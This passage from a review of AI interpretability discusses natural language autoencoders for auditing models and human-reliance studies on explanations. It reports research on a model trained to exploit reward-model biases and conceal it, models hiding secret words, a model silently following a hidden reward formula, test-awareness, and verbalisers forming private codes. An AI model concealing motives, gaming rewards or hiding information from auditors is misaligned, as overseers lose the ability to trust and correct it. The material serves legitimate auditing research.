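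A separate experiment also suggests that activations hold this kind of information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to name the first language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better from the essays alone, so an auditor should also try giving the original text to a capable model.

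### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with a known flaw. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

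The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the flawed model and use tools. To succeed, its report had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, so finding a habit such as the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had first graded 22 of them by hand and adjusted its instructions until its grades matched theirs.

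Without access to the training data, the auditor won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected those habits. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the fictional Oxford study, although the text used to train the NLA never mentioned it. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it inherited what that model had learned.

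This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also helped, because the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

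The NLA gave no benefit when the auditor could search only the first-stage training text, which contained the invented documents. The auditor often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The NLA did help when the auditor could search all the training data, because the auditor tended to look in the later stages and miss the documents.

### Invented details, single layers and cost

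NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more accurate than specific details, and claims that recurred in explanations from several points in a text were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading for themes and checking findings by other methods. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

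Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, using another language model as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the text became vague. For example, an ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola when explaining a notice about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards, while the one trained with the extra reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only in the last 50 training steps made the claims substantially more accurate without making them much vaguer.

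The original NLAs also read only one layer at a time. Bazzani and Mossing used models trained to keep a secret word, and for six of them the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it had trained on. An NLA given activations from 28 layers at once did better on these models and about as well or better on most other tests. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the NLA the difference between the activations of a model of this kind and those of the original model it came from. This revealed the secret word for most of the models. The method could help an auditor who suspects that a particular round of training introduced a shortcut and who has a copy of the model from before that round.

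An NLA generates about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation it explains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor of a longer text has to choose which parts to explain and may miss the place where the cue matters.

### Testing an explanation by editing it

The reconstructor makes it possible to test whether an explanation has anything to do with the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, with "house" for "habit" and "cheese" for "carrots". They ran both texts through the reconstructor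 and added the difference to the model's own activation:

new activation = original activation + strength × (reconstruction from edited text − reconstruction from original text)

The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of its other completions were odd. The failures may mean that the plan for the rhyme is spread over several words or layers, or that the reconstruction was too rough.

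The mouse edit could have worked just by making mouse-related words more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the explanations, changing only the idea of a reward for even numbers to that of a penalty. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

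### Whether reconstruction shows that an explanation is true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine an explanation with the claims that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could leave the score unchanged.

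Other studies support this criticism of the score. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a publicly released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher because the test misses some claims that matter, but even at several times that figure, the score would not check most of the details. Bazzani and Mossing also found that some explanations, including those about how the model solved maths problems, became less useful late in training while reconstruction continued to improve.

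The two copies can develop a private code. In Dingeto's experiments with made-up stories, where the correct description was known, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. For example, if a verbaliser always wrote "the door was blue" when a story contained a cat, the reconstructor would learn to interpret a blue door as a cat. Most of this dependence disappeared when Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had been trained separately.

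Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in explanations by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of codes that depended on exact wording. But this check might miss a code made of false statements, because a paraphrase of a false statement such as "the door was blue" keeps its meaning. Using a separately trained reconstructor would be a better test.

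The objection is weaker against the paper's case studies, because none relies on the reconstruction score alone. In the language-switching case, the evidence was the faulty training data. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. If the explanations had been wrong, these checks could have exposed the error.

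Šekrst and Geld acknowledge the checks but argue that some of them prove less than they seem to. In the odd-number experiment, the edit shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that it represents a "belief" about rewards, since it could represent the instructions themselves. This distinction matters little to someone looking for a shortcut, who mainly needs to know whether the reward formula changes the answer.

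NLA explanations suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, these explanations tended to become less common. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the activation only represented how artificial a prompt looked. They also note that nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so independent checks are weakest for claims about hidden thoughts, where developers most want to use NLAs.

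### Predicting the effect of a cue

An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know whether the output would change without the cue. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading activations helps predict this. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours from language models and measured how editing the prompts changed those behaviours. A post about the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, describes the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also use a tool such as an NLA up to five times. Its predictions were no better with the tools than when it read the conversation alone.

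Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit in a hint test on Qwen3-8B. They put a black square beside the correct options in 30 multiple-choice questions and beside a wrong option in the next one. A judge then tried to tell from the NLA's explanation which of the model's mistakes the square had caused. None of the improvements to the NLA raised the judge's score, nor did training beyond the first 100 steps.

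Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better verbaliser wouldn't solve the problem. When an NLA's explanations keep mentioning the hospital's name in an X-ray report, the auditor can delete the name and run the model again to see whether the output changes.

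## How explanations change people's trust

The auditors in the last two sections could edit a model's input and run the model again. A doctor who sees a model's diagnosis and a heatmap usually can't do that, but still has to decide whether to accept the diagnosis. The explanation helps only if it improves such decisions. Researchers test this by giving some people a model's answer with an explanation and others the answer alone.

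### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its advice if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. The usual measures are:

overreliance rate = wrong advice that people follow / all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice that people reject / all right advice

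Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much. High trust ratings also don't show whether people accept the right answers.

Suppose a person accepts 70% of a model's answers and sets the rest aside, deciding those cases alone and getting 70% of them right. Adding an explanation raises acceptance to 90%, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. The accuracy of person and model together is:

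joint accuracy = (share accepted × model's accuracy) + (share decided alone × person's accuracy)

| Model's accuracy | Answers accepted | Right by accepting | Right by deciding alone | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 56% | 21% | 77% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 7% | 79% |
| 50% | 70% | 35% | 21% | 56% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 7% | 52% |

The explanation raises the overreliance rate from 70% to 90% with both models. With the more accurate model, the extra right answers outnumber the extra wrong ones, so a study that reported only joint accuracy would not show this increase in overreliance. In this example, accepting more of the model's answers raises joint accuracy when the model is more accurate than the person deciding alone and lowers it when the model is less accurate.

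An explanation would be much more useful if it helped the person tell right answers from wrong ones. If the person accepted 90% of the 80%-accurate model's right answers but only 50% of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy would be 84.6%, higher than either could reach alone.

The hospital-tag model from the first section is right 90% of the time at its own hospital and 50% of the time at the second. With the same increase in acceptance, joint accuracy would rise from 84% to 88% at the first hospital and fall from 56% to 52% at the second. A trial at the first hospital would make the explanation look beneficial.

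### Agreement that the model didn't cause

People can make the same mistake as a model without being influenced by it, and the overreliance rate counts those cases too. An experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, shows how much this can matter. They asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4, a language model that is now obsolete, gave advice that was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often people gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 when it was wrong:

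| What people saw | Trained tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4's answer | 66% | 76% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 65% | 79% |
| Answer and written reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Answer, highlighting and reasoning | 72% | 84% |

People who saw no advice still made more than half of GPT-4's mistakes. Seeing its answer raised that share by only 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the others. Written reasoning raised it further, while highlighting had no significant effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed people's overall accuracy, but both increased the time per judgement from 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13. The percentages are rough because each person saw only four of GPT-4's mistakes under each condition.

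Most researchers now deal with this problem by asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice, then looking at the cases where the two differ. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 studies did this. This method separates influence from coincidence, but it may also make people more careful, because they have already thought about the case when they see the advice. An experiment on apartment prices, described below, suggests that this can happen.

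### Explanations that made people agree more

Several early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in these studies were more accurate alone than people were, with or without a model's help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the model is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them accept more of the model's answers will improve their results, even if they don't understand the explanation.

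*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so the improvement in accuracy shows that explanations can persuade people to follow good advice. It can't show what the same explanations would do when the advice is bad, as the researchers acknowledge.

Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which blindly following the model wouldn't help much. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They picked examples where the model was about as accurate as people, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

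Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually the words LIME had identified as important. For logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the model alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

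By contrast, when the model was wrong about book reviews, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and participants learned the correct answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who had seen obvious mistakes became less willing to follow the model.

The confidence scores may have left little for explanations to add. The team had recalibrated the scores, and in each set of 50 reviews, seven of the model's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest scores. The team also tested showing explanations for both possible answers when confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

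### Missing a mistake in plain view

One reason LIME's explanations didn't help may be that they weren't faithful. But people can also miss a model's mistakes when they see exactly how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

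The model was a formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some people saw these fixed amounts and others saw only the prediction. The researchers chose the apartments and formulas so that, with one exception, everyone saw the same predictions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

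In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. They didn't follow the model's predictions significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was chosen so that the formula would get its price wrong. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. Those who saw the two-feature version gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, even though the $350,000 figure that caused the mistake was on their screens.

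The researchers found the same result in a second experiment, which used lower prices typical of the United States as a whole. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the researchers no longer found that seeing the formula made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake, but only if they didn't get the message.

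The researchers suspect that people paid less attention to the apartment because the formula gave them too much to look at. Their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, and the test apartment was invented, so it had no real sale price. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that a faithful explanation is enough to help people catch a model's mistakes. The warning message helped because it directed people to the part of the input where the model was likely to fail.

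### Data scientists and doctors

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, but specialists can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or an additive model like those in the section on response curves. The exercise used American census data about income and contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, as careless developers sometimes do with missing values, and this produced a spike in predicted income at 38.

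Four of the 11 participants noticed a problem with the spike. Another who saw the spike wasn't sure of the reason for it but concluded, "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, though they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the names of the least important features appeared beside the highest scores. They rated the model as less reasonable than the other participants did, but not significantly less ready for use. Only 18.3% of all participants rated the model's readiness low, and another 14.2% were neutral. More experienced participants were less easily misled. People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately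 than those who used SHAP.

A rating in a survey has no consequences, so some of these people might have been more careful with a real product. Kaur (2024) cites several studies of practitioners and the public that also found people misusing such tools and trusting them too much.

Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians with a deliberately biased model. From April 2022 to January 2023, clinicians in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

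Predictions and explanations from a normal model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no help, as Patient Safety Learning reports in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent the drop.

This is especially worrying because the explanations did highlight the irrelevant features the model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Low bone density is a sign of age, so a clinician who recognised it could have worked out that the model was relying on age. To do so, the clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that its density mattered, and decide that density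 shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

The clinicians also had little chance to see a pattern. Each saw only six of the AI's predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). An auditor could have compared heatmaps from hundreds of patients. The result is consistent with the study of 200 people, who conclusively rejected flawed models only when they had both a warning and a list of named concepts.

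Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The increase from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant.

Explanations can also mislead people by design. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that such explanations could lead experts in the relevant field to trust a problematic model. They warn that even a high-fidelity explanation may not reflect a model's biases.

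### Answers that come with reasons

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, and these reasons aren't always faithful. Yet nine of the 16 people interviewed for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) treated at least some of ChatGPT's responses as describing how it had reached its answers.

The team then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in an earlier test. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers used ChatGPT to prepare Theta's explanations and added links to real web pages in some versions.

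| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more so with right ones, so overall accuracy rose by about three points. This is better than the worked example, where acceptance rose equally for both. The result may partly reflect the choice of questions, because people already agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers, which sounded more plausible than the right ones, before seeing any explanation.

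Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. If the rates in the table stayed the same, adding an explanation to the sources would help people when the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Below that, they would do better with sources alone. A developer of a generally accurate model would therefore have a good reason to include explanations, even though the explanations would make the model's remaining mistakes more convincing.

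When the model's answer was wrong, explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question and more confident in their own answers. Without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question after 65.3% of the wrong answers, and their confidence averaged 4.92 on a seven-point scale. With an explanation, those figures were 27.6% and 5.47.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, although only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained one, and most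 people still agreed with those answers.

Kim and colleagues used answers from 2024, and current models would probably get more of these questions right. But several leading models guess at least half the time when they don't know the answer, so users will still receive confident wrong answers. The explanations for those guesses may also contain fewer obvious contradictions than ChatGPT's did.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

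Explanations don't always increase overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Many earlier explanations didn't reduce that effort, so there was no reason to expect them to reduce overreliance. Explanations can reduce it when they make checking easier. A simple version of the calculation is that checking is worthwhile if:

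chance that the answer is wrong × benefit of catching the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an editor thinks that 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and that catching a wrong one saves 30 minutes of corrections later. On average, then, checking an answer saves three minutes of corrections. If checking takes five minutes, the editor will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the time to two minutes makes checking worthwhile.

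But the same explanation may also make the answer seem more likely to be right. If the editor now thinks that only 5% of answers are wrong, checking is worth just 1.5 minutes and no longer seems worthwhile. Whether an explanation reduces overreliance would then depend on which effect is larger. This would explain many of the results above, though few of the experiments measured people's expectations directly.

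Some explanations make a model's answer very easy to check. If a model classifies 8,633 as not prime and gives the factors 89 × 97, a reader can confirm the answer with one multiplication. A heatmap of an X-ray doesn't allow such a quick check, because a doctor still has to read the X-ray to know whether the diagnosis is right. The sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues fall between these two cases. When people opened at least one source for a wrong answer, they gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they opened none. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

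The multiplication would be just as useful if the model had reached its answer in some other way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities. An explanation that is easy to check helps a person judge whether one answer is right, but detecting a shortcut in the model requires a faithful explanation.

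Other studies suggest that making people think helps more than showing them additional information. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, explanations based on important features or similar examples generally had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did showing the model's uncertainty. Measures that made people think before accepting an answer, or gave them a second opinion, tended to help. The review doesn't combine the results into an average effect, and 20 of its 22 studies tested people without relevant expertise, so it is weak evidence of what would work for doctors.

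In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 patients with help from a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each case. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, the doctors switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

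The researchers then showed people with low trust in the AI reasons why it might be right, and people with high trust reasons why it might be wrong. Across doctors and members of the public, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but not underreliance.

These results are promising, but they come from small groups (20 doctors for each version of the experiment). The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every case, because the researchers couldn't estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone.

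For a doctor using the X-ray model, a more direct aid might be to show the model's diagnosis before and after software erases the tag. If erasing the tag changed "sick" to "healthy", the doctor could see the problem without interpreting a heatmap. This would work only for cues that someone already suspected, and the developer would need to test it with doctors on both right and wrong diagnoses.
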